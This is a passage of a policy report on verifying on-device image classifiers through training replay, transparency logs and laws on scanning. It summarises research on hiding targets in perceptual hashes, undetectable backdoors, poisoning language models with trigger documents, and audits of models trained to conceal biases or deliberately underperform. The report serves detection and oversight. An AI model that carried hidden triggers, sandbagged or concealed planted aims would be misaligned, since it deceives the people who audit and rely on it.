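RepOps itself also needs scrutiny. Donaghy and colleagues call it proprietary, although they list it among the things they provide. If outsiders can't read its code, they have to trust Gensyn's program to check Gensyn's run. Someone will also need to preserve old versions, because Gensyn warns that newer releases of a related tool, which runs finished models reproducibly, may not reproduce records from earlier ones.

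### Would a replay reveal an added target?

Suppose a phone maker trains a nudity classifier and labels 300 photographs of a banned political symbol as nudity. If the maker leaves them out of the published data, an auditor who replays a training step that used them will get the wrong hash. If the maker includes them, every hash will match, and someone will have to find the photographs in the data.

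This is still a large improvement, because people can look at photographs and can't read weights. It is less than a programmer gets from Signal's source code, though, because a programmer could recognize a line of code that reports pictures of a flag, while looking at a training example doesn't show what the model will learn from it. The example may even be one of the disguised ones that Abelson and colleagues warned about. Donaghy and colleagues say an audit makes it possible to be "absolutely certain which biases may be present", but an auditor can be certain which data went in without knowing what the model learned from it.

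Gensyn's collection also has 332 million documents, which would take a person more than ten years to read at one per second without sleep. A computer could search it for a particular symbol if someone thought to look for it. Gensyn relied mostly on the public collections' own filters, so the data could include a stranger's malicious web page and the audit would still succeed.

Training would be much easier to replay for a phone's image classifier than for a language model. If the classifier were about the size of ResNet-50, one outsider could probably repeat the whole training run alone. The maker would also have to publish any later step that compressed the model for the phone, so that outsiders could rebuild a file whose hash matched the one in the log.

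### Training data that nobody may publish

The maker of an abuse-image classifier cannot publish its training images, just as Apple could not publish the images behind its list. Publishing them would also harm the children in them again. A scam detector trained on recorded calls would raise a milder version of the problem, because the recordings may contain victims' voices and bank details.

Instead, the company could publish a hash of the data and let chosen auditors see the originals. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) built a prototype of part of this using a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The chip records hashes of the machine's software at startup, then signs a certificate that ties the training program and a hash of the data to the finished weights. Someone with access to the data can hash it again and compare the result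 with the certificate. The prototype records the training instead of repeating it, so it avoids RepOps and its fivefold slowdown, but people have to trust the chip.

It is far from ready for this use. Aguirre and Millet say it covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and accepts only publicly available online data. No third party had audited it, and it does not detect malicious examples in the data.

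Auditors who could lawfully hold the images could replay the training themselves instead of relying on the chip. If the resulting weights had the same hash as the logged weights, the auditors would know that those images had produced the classifier. They would then examine the images and add a signed statement to the log, and phones could refuse any classifier without such a statement.

Auditors might need to look at only a sample. If 100 pictures in a collection of a million showed a banned symbol, auditors who looked at 10,000 random pictures would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one, and looking at 30,000 would raise that to 95%. Software could first set aside pictures already in child-safety organisations' collections, so that staff had fewer to look at. But someone would still have to trust those collections, and as with Apple's photo-matching list, the organisations allowed to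 do the audit might be the ones that supplied the images.

The signed statement should therefore name the suppliers, give the number of pictures the auditors looked at and how they chose them, and mention any limits on the audit, unlike the auditor's report on Symantec's Korean partner.

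## A second purpose hidden in a published model

A researcher with a witnessed log and a copy of the weights still has to work out what a phone's classifier looks for. Experiments and proofs since 2022 show how a maker could hide a target in the weights and how much a determined tester could find.

### An image matcher that also recognised a face

Apple's NeuralHash was a trained neural network, and one network can be trained for two jobs. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, tested whether the supplier of such a perceptual hash could make it find new photographs of one chosen person while still matching copies of known images. They considered a supplier acting under a government mandate, with phones reporting every match.

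The researchers chose ten people from a public collection of face photographs and trained one doctored model for each, using 100 pictures of that person. They also trained ten ordinary models. For the matching job, they tested the models on 25,000 pictures, about a fifth of which were copies or edited copies of pictures in a reference set of a million. For the hidden job, they used unseen photographs of each target mixed with photographs of thousands of other people. The table gives the median results.

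| Test | Ordinary models | Doctored models |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the target that the model flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photographs of other people that it matched to earlier ones of the same person | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Score for detecting copies (out of 100) | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| False alarms per million everyday pictures | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The doctored models' ordinary performance did not reveal the tampering. They had not become general face recognisers, a change an auditor might have noticed, and their internal activity looked much the same for pictures with and without faces.

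The target must still have an entry on the list of hashes, because a phone flags a photo only if its hash is close to one on the list, and an auditor would ask why a politician's portrait was among the abuse images. The doctored model gives most photographs of the target nearly the same hash, so one entry is enough. To disguise that entry, Jain and colleagues altered an unrelated picture very slightly until it had the same hash, using photographs of dogs in place of illegal images. Abelson and colleagues had described this way of getting past auditors for a single photograph, and the doctored model extends it to most pictures of one person, including future ones.

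The attack has limits. It worked almost as well with 50 training photographs as with 100, but much worse with fewer than 50. A single model trained to find all ten people recognised 51.3% of new photographs of them.

An auditor who has pictures of the target could detect the second purpose by testing the model on them, and Jain and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The target could run the same test without seeing the list. An ordinary model would give unrelated hashes for a dozen different photographs of the target, while the doctored model would give most of them similar hashes. But nobody would test their own photographs without suspecting that they might be the target.

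### What the 2022 theorem proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a model's maker could hide something in it that no test would find. In one example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can get an application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount.

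They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the tampered model from an honest one. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For every such test, this difference must be close to zero:

|P(the test accuses the tampered model) − P(the test accuses the honest model)|

The first of their two main results covers any model, provided that the tester can only feed it inputs and read its answers. The maker adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest. Without the signing key, nobody can find even one input on which the tampered and original models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Ordinary digital signatures need the same assumption. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad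 and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the weights are public, anyone who inspects them can easily find the signature check, although they still couldn't trigger it.

The second result holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data, but it covers only a narrow class of networks, those with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed during training. The maker draws those weights from a distribution with a secret pattern and then trains honestly. Spotting the pattern would mean solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable, including the lattice problems behind quantum-resistant encryption.

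Replaying the training from the published starting numbers would reproduce this backdoor exactly. A run like OPEN-1B should make such a backdoor harder to plant, because Donaghy and colleagues calculate each random number from a seed with a fixed formula. The maker could try many seeds but couldn't write a chosen pattern into the numbers.

The theorem applies only to backdoors set off by inputs that are vanishingly rare in ordinary data, so even for the networks it covers, it doesn't show that nobody can ever know what a model looks for. If a tampered classifier reacted to everyday photographs of a flag, a tester could try some and see the difference. The theorem is about people who hold the key and alter their own inputs, such as a collector who wants abuse images to get past a scanner. A government that wants to find protesters needs the classifier to react to photographs taken by people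 who have never heard of the key, and the proof doesn't cover that kind of target. The target still isn't easy to find, since nobody has a method for listing everything a network responds to.

Later work studies networks closer to those that phones use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove undetectability for already trained image classifiers, including ResNets. The honest model in their proof is a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights, so the proof does not cover a tester who has the original file. Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in a ResNet and another common type of image classifier by changing only the last layer. They conjecture that these backdoors are undetectable, assuming the tester has no clean copy.

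Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for deep networks, that even unlimited computing power would barely help the tester detect the backdoor. The backdoor lets its owner produce very different inputs with almost identical outputs, so in a perceptual hash the owner could create false matches at will. The result holds only if the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes and the later layers don't exaggerate or erase small differences. They also note that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can fool the model more effectively than the person who has it.

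A log could invalidate the assumption that Eggen and colleagues rely on. If the previous release was clean and someone kept it, a new release that differed only in its last layer would look odd. The maker could disguise this change by retraining the whole model at the same time. If the backdoor was in the first release, no clean copy would exist for comparison.

### Planting a behaviour with 250 documents

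Someone who hides something in a model doesn't have to work for its maker. Language models learn from large collections of web pages, and anyone can publish one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever it saw the phrase.

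The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they taught one to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

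OPEN-1B is within the range of sizes they tested. Auditors who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents from its 332 million training documents would have less than a 1% chance of finding any of 250 poisoned ones, and they couldn't search for the trigger phrase without knowing it.

These were crude behaviours in language models, and a phone's image classifier might need more or fewer examples. A secret trigger phrase is also a poor way to search for strangers' protest photographs, for the same reason that a secret key is.

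### How many pictures would a tester need?

Suppose an update makes a nudity classifier flag a banned symbol too, and that this adds one flag for every 10,000 photographs in a large general collection. If a tester runs n random photographs through the classifier, the chance of getting at least one of the new flags is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

which reaches 95% at about 30,000 photographs.

But a single flagged picture of a symbol would look like an ordinary mistake. Suppose the classifier raises 2,800 false alarms per million pictures, roughly the rate of both kinds of model in the Jain experiment. The 30,000 photographs would then produce about 84 ordinary false alarms and three flags for the symbol. If the tester began to suspect a pattern after seeing the symbol three times among the flagged pictures, 63,000 photographs would give a 95% chance of reaching that point, with about 176 ordinary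 false alarms to look through.

A tester who only counted the flags would do far worse, needing about three million photographs. The expected rise in the count over n photographs is n/10,000, and chance alone moves the count by about √(0.0028n). The rise has to be about 3.3 times the chance variation for the tester to have a 95% chance of noticing it, with a 5% risk of a false accusation.

| What the tester does | Photographs needed for a 95% chance |
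|---|---|
| Guesses the target and tries pictures of it | 3 |
| Waits for one flagged picture of the symbol | 30,000 |
| Waits for three of them | 63,000 |
| Only compares the number of flags with the usual rate | 3 million |
| Uses a collection that doesn't contain the symbol | No number is enough |

If the classifier recognises 67% of pictures of its target, as the doctored models did, three pictures give a 96% chance of at least one flag (first row).

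The last row shows why random probing can fail completely. The 1/10,000 in the formula depends on the tester's collection. If the collection came from a country where nobody displays the symbol, that number is zero, and so is the chance of a flag, however many pictures the tester uses. A hidden face is harder still to find, because a billion holiday photographs may not include that person once.

Testing a guess takes little effort, however. At three pictures each, 30,000 photographs would cover 10,000 guesses. Political parties, religious groups and press archives could supply pictures of what they expect a government to look for, and a tester could run the whole set through every new release. The tests would still miss someone who isn't famous and whom no organisation thinks to include.

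### Audits that found planted aims

Researchers have run blind exercises in which one team plants an aim in a language model and others try to find it. In one that Marks and colleagues held in 2025, three of four teams found the hidden aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that auditors in another 2025 exercise had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and on which tasks, and got one of the five right.

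*AuditBench* has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a mild preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to admit to these behaviours, then had an AI auditor try to identify them. The auditor could make ten guesses per model, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. By chatting with the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool they tried, which gets a second AI to write many openings for the model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. In the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

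Access to the weights helped less than one might expect, since tools that read the network's internal activity did worse overall than the best tools that only prompted it. One model gave only praise to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely revealed this behaviour. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

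Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable auditors to use the tools better, which could raise these success rates. They also warn that behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely, so auditors may succeed less often in real cases.

An image classifier can't write out its own trigger like this, but testers can work backwards from its weights to find a change to the picture that sets off a response. This was arguably the most successful method in TrojAI, a multi-year US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Another method, which needs less computation, looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It worked best on small models when testers had reference models to compare them with. That is encouraging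 for phone classifiers, and a log of old releases would help testers build up a set of reference models.

The programme also found that models develop similar weaknesses by accident, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass. A tester who finds a strange trigger has therefore found a fault, but may not be able to show that anyone planted it.

### Comparing one release with the next

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) proposes reviewing AI models the way programmers usually review updated software, by looking at what changed instead of rereading everything. A log helps because it keeps a fixed record of which releases existed and in what order.

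For an image classifier, the simplest comparison is to run the old and new releases on the same photographs and look at the ones whose scores changed most. This excludes most of the old mistakes, because both releases make them. The tester doesn't need to guess the new target or know what the outputs mean. That would help with SafetyCore, whose four outputs Guyomard and colleagues had to interpret without labels. The photographs still have to include the target, and ordinary retraining also changes scores.

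Language models offer more to compare, because they give a score to every possible next word. Kocher and colleagues use random web text that has nothing to do with the suspected change:

1. Feed the same text x to both releases.
2. For each word v, calculate the difference D = (new release's score for v after x) − (old release's score for v after x).
3. At each position in the text, list the words with the largest D.
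4. Count which words appear on these lists most often.

After a model gets extra training on documents about baking, words such as "cake" rank highest even when the text is about something else. On models with planted biases, this ranking pointed to more than a third of the biases without any targeted questions.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the networks' internal activity instead. An AI investigator with these comparisons was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the extra training as one that could only ask questions, and over 30 times better on the details. But mixing unrelated text into the extra training removed most of the trace. A careful attacker would add such text on purpose, and a large routine update might include it by accident. The method of Kocher and colleagues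 held up better, even with twice as much unrelated text as planted text.

Comparison also helps with changes that nobody thought to test for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, note that standard tests catch only what their designers had in mind. Their method, in which a language model describes how two models behave differently, did about as well as one that analysed the networks' internals. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that it is still difficult to tell whether the extra training caused a difference. A company that wanted outsiders to check its work could make this easier by logging each small change as a separate release.

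### What a log makes findable later

Somebody has to keep the files whose hashes are logged. If a university copied each release of a phone's classifier, it could later use the log to prove that its copies were genuine.

Suppose that two years after an update, several people notice that their phones blur a party's symbol. A researcher could run pictures of the symbol through all the saved releases and find the first one that flagged it. The same test works for a hidden face once the person has reason to suspect it, and for a poisoned trigger phrase once somebody discovers it. The log lets anyone repeat the test and see when the release was published. But someone must first suspect a problem, and the log does nothing for people whom the classifier reported in the meantime.

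A backdoor with a secret key could go undetected through years of such tests, but the saved releases would become useful if an altered picture leaked. In the 2022 construction for networks with random numbers, the same secret pattern works on every input, so anyone with both the altered picture and the original could recover the key by subtracting one from the other. They could then try it on other pictures and on every saved release. With the signature-based backdoor, people could use a leaked picture to find which releases respond to it, but not to make another altered picture.

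If a target has been in the model since its first release, a researcher has no earlier version without it to compare and can only test the model on pictures. If nobody outside the company kept the file, the log holds the fingerprint of a model that only the company can produce. Requiring makers to deposit each release with an independent archive would close that gap, even if the archive kept the weights private until a court or regulator asked for them.

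## Secret legal orders and compulsory scanning

A transparency log deters people who fear being caught. A government that orders a change to a phone's software has less to fear, because it can make the change lawful and forbid the company to mention it. Britain gave Apple such a secret order in early 2025, over encrypted backups. Britain also plans to require nudity filters on children's phones by law, and EU negotiators are arguing about how far companies may scan private messages.

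### The order to Apple

Advanced Data Protection is an optional iCloud setting that keeps the encryption keys for backups, photos and most other data only on the customer's devices, so Apple can't read the data even when it receives a lawful request. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, responded with a technical capability notice, an order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The text is secret, but according to Martin (2026), in *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, it demanded that Apple remain able to read the content of iCloud accounts.

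The Washington Post revealed the order in February 2025, and Apple withdrew the feature from Britain that month. Apple gave no reason, and The Record pointed out that the law would have barred Apple from naming a notice as the cause. Martin thinks Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature.

The government also tried to keep the court case secret. When Apple challenged the notice, the Home Secretary asked the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases, to hide even the names of the parties. The tribunal published them in April 2025. US lawmakers asked the tribunal for permission to discuss the notice with Congress, but it said it had no power to give it, Computer Weekly reported. By then President Trump had publicly compared the demand to something one hears about China. In February 2026, Britain's information regulator still allowed the Home Office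 to refuse to say whether it held information about a notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). Campaigners with a separate challenge had to prepare for a hearing on "assumed facts", which Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders* described as sustaining a fiction.

Britain reportedly withdrew the first notice and issued a second that covers only British users. Apple returned to the tribunal in August 2026 to fight the second notice (Constantin, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, 2026). In its judgment of 19 November, the tribunal stated that the government had given Apple a notice, ending 21 months of official silence (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, 2026).

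The ruling is narrow. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the tribunal inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind several press reports, so confirming the notice would tell hostile states little they didn't already know. A notice that had never leaked might well stay secret under the same reasoning. The tribunal also agreed that publishing the notice's contents would damage national security. It has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

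*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson who compared the power to a judge's authority to let police search a home or open a parcel, and said the notice only requires Apple to keep giving help it has given for years. Without Advanced Data Protection, Apple does have the keys to most iCloud data and can answer warrants. But everyone in Britain loses that protection so that police can reach a few suspects.

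As of 21 November, new British customers still couldn't turn the setting on. Those who already had it on will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline.

### How an ordered change would look in a log

Customers could see Apple's withdrawal because a setting disappeared. Secretly obeying the order would have been harder to notice. For customers who already had the setting on, the keys existed only on their devices, so software on those devices would have had to send the keys to Apple.

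If phones ran only system software that had a witnessed log entry, Apple would have had to log the key-sending software before a phone would run it. Kleidermacher's claim that logging makes secret updates infeasible depends on this restriction, because without it phones could run the software unlogged.

Whether the log entry would alert anyone depends on how Apple packaged the change. A special build for British phones would give one version number two hashes, and if the log listed builds by country, readers would ask why. Apple could more easily put the code in its next worldwide release and activate it only for British accounts. The entry for that release would look like any other. But the code would be on phones everywhere, and a researcher in Berlin, who has no duty of secrecy under British law, could find it and publish the finding.

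If the code was already on the phone and needed only a changed setting from Apple's servers, a log of software would record nothing.

An order to widen a classifier would be easier to hide. Nothing public suggests that Britain has used a notice for this, but a nudity classifier retrained to recognise a banned symbol as well would appear in the log as one more hash on the usual schedule, and the researcher in Berlin can't read weights the way people read code. A company that logs only hashes can obey a secrecy order by saying nothing, but if the log also required a signed description of each target, the company would have to disclose the new target, sign a false statement or withdraw the feature. Apple chose withdrawal in 2025, and a company in the same position might do so again.

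The government could instead go after the log. It could order the operator to show one phone a false version and order witnesses to sign it. If a log has n witnesses, and both phones and monitors require k signatures, then at least

2k − n

witnesses must sign both versions for the fraud to work. Under the two-of-three rule in Valsorda's demonstration, a single order to a witness in London would be enough. Under an eight-of-ten rule, the government would have to compel six. Those six should not all live in the same country, or in a group of countries that enforce each other's orders. Apple's 2021 plan relied on a similar spread of jurisdictions for its list of images.

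### Britain's plan for children's phones

Under an open order, everyone knows about the filter, but few people can tell what it has learned to recognise. In June 2026 the British government gave Apple and Google three months to detect and block nude images on children's devices, and threatened legislation and fines if they did not. On 8 September Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told the House of Commons that the companies had made significant commitments but that these were not enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*). Nandy promised a law but gave no date.

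*UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) sets out the government's three principles for a nude-image filter on devices. Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send a nude image with any feature of the device, including the camera and third-party apps. The filter must be on by default. Only an adult who has passed an age check may get past it. The government said it would reconsider the law if the companies built the protection themselves.

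On such a phone, the classifier would have to examine pictures from every app. Google defends SafetyCore by saying that people can switch off the features that use it, but they could not do so on a child's phone or on the phone of an adult who had not passed the age check. A hidden target in the classifier would also affect everything on the screen instead of one messaging app.

None of the three principles covers logging, publication of the classifier or outside checks on its updates. Without these, owners might struggle to recognise a deliberate change. If the filter wrongly blocked 2,800 of every million harmless pictures, about the rate in the Jain experiment, a child who saw 500 pictures a day would have one or two wrongly blocked. If the filter were then deliberately changed to block a picture of a flag, that block would look like another mistake.

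Bergmann (2026), in *Großbritannien*, describes a cross-party campaign to go further, led by the Conservative peer Lord Nash and the Labour MP Jess Phillips, who was safeguarding minister until May. The campaigners want every phone and tablet, whatever the owner's age, to recognise images of child sexual abuse and obscure them before displaying them. Phones already sold would get the filter through a compulsory update. If the government doesn't adopt the idea, Nash intends to propose it as an amendment to a planned national security bill, though the House of Lords has rejected similar amendments.

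The campaign explicitly includes AI-generated images, which a list of known images would miss, so phones would need a classifier trained on pictures that are illegal to publish. Bergmann notes that the proposals don't specify how accurate the filter must be or what should happen after a false alarm. The article doesn't mention any provision for outsiders to verify the filter.

### The case for detection

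Child-protection organisations have strong evidence that abuse has moved onto children's own phones. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that identifies abuse images online, said that 91% of the reports it dealt with in 2024 included images that children had made of themselves, often because they had been groomed or blackmailed. Its service for young people who want their own pictures removed received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025, the department says. The charity confirmed more than 312,000 reports of abuse material in 2025, and the number of AI-generated abuse videos it found rose from 13 to about 3,440 in a year, according to Bergmann.

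Matching against a list of known images can't help a child who is about to send the first picture to a blackmailer. A classifier on the phone might, and it can do so without sending a report to anyone else. Filters that parents must switch on don't protect children whose parents don't know about them, which is a good argument for turning the filters on by default.

The organisations' strongest case is therefore for the kind of target that outsiders find hardest to verify. But they could make it verifiable without giving up much. Publishing a nudity classifier's hash and a description of its categories would hardly help a blackmailer, who already knows that the phone scans for nudity. Publishing the weights would help somewhat more, because people could use them to practise evading the filter.

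Detection also causes harms that these figures leave out. Bergmann reports that almost half of the about 206,000 tips German police received from the United States in 2024 were not relevant under criminal law. A reporting system can therefore draw many people into investigations needlessly. This share isn't a software error rate, though, because a picture can be reportable in one country and legal in another. The planned nudity filter would also block pictures instead of reporting people.

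### The EU regulation

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for a regulation on child sexual abuse, which opponents call Chat Control, would have allowed authorities to order the scanning of encrypted messages. Member states reached a common position only in November 2025. That position would require platforms to assess the risk of abuse on their services and would create a new EU Centre (Pingen 2025, *CSAM Regulation*). The Commission, the Council (the member states) and the European Parliament must now negotiate the final text.

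By June 2026 the three had provisionally agreed to leave out end-to-end encrypted content. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains that in late November they were still arguing over unencrypted content, which providers may scan voluntarily under a temporary regulation that exempts encrypted messages and expires on 3 April 2028. At least nine governments want to let providers look for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to allow searches only for known images, only of specific users and only with prior approval, which Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, describes as a judge's permission.

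Encrypted messages may not stay excluded from the voluntary scheme. On 1 December the French outlet Contexte published a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, to drop the explicit protection of these messages. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported the next day that the German Bar Association had warned this could permit client-side scanning.

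Nearly 600 security and privacy researchers urged governments to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) by Patrick Breyer, who campaigns against the regulation. The Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless it secured a deal without delay, according to O'Keeffe's *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (2026). The negotiators were due to finish on 8 December, but on 2 December Reuter considered a deal far from certain, and there was still no agreement as of 6 December. If the talks fail, the temporary regulation stays in force.

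The main disputes are over whom providers may search, what they may look for and who must approve it. A judge can decide those questions in a particular case without being able to tell whether the scanning software does anything else. None of the reported disputes is about whether to keep a public log of the software or its targets. The EU Centre would be a natural choice to keep one, because the Commission's proposal put it in charge of the databases that detection software uses.

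Parliament's preference for searching only named suspects would also conflict with a transparency log if anyone extended it to phones, because a log should expose software built for one suspect's phone. A provider could instead give every phone the same logged scanner and use a server to switch it on for suspects, but the public would then have to trust a setting that isn't logged.

### What a law could require

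A law could require what no phone maker yet does voluntarily. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that any country had imposed the duties in this table on makers of phone classifiers.

| Duty | What it would mean | Closest existing rule or proposal | Already law anywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged targets | A witnessed entry for every list, classifier, threshold and instruction before a phone uses it | Browser makers' rules for website certificates | No sign of it |
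| Named approvers | Identified organisations sign each new target | Parliament's demand for prior approval of searches | No sign of it |
| Notice of changes | The public learns of a new target before it takes effect | Anthropic's voluntary publication of its chat prompts | No sign of it |
| Penalties for unlogged updates | Fines for the company, and phones that refuse the file | Browsers' refusal of unlogged certificates | No sign of it |

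The wording of the first duty would matter most. If the law required companies only to log their software, their entries could be as uninformative as those in Google's app log. The law should require a description of each target and explicitly cover thresholds and remote settings.

Approvers would need the right to test the classifier and, where the law allows it, to see the training images. At least one approver should be outside the country that wants the filter, since a secret order could compel every approver inside it.

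Child-protection bodies would have most reason to object to the notice period, because 30 days is too long to wait before scanning for new abuse images. A law could let additions to an approved list of abuse images take effect immediately, provided the company logs them the same day. The waiting period would still apply to new categories, lower thresholds and changes such as reporting pictures that the phone used to blur.

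Fines alone would come too late for people already affected by a covert update, so the law should also require phones to reject unlogged files. The British government's threatened fines are for companies that fail to filter, so the law would need a separate penalty for companies that filter too much.

These duties would achieve little if a secret notice could override them, so the law would have to state that no order can require a company to install unlogged software or sign a false description. Police could still keep a suspect's name and the reasons for an investigation secret, and obtain warrants for data the company already has. A government might also ask to log the commitment to a sensitive target but delay publishing its description. The public would then know that something had changed but not what, so a judge would have to limit the delay.
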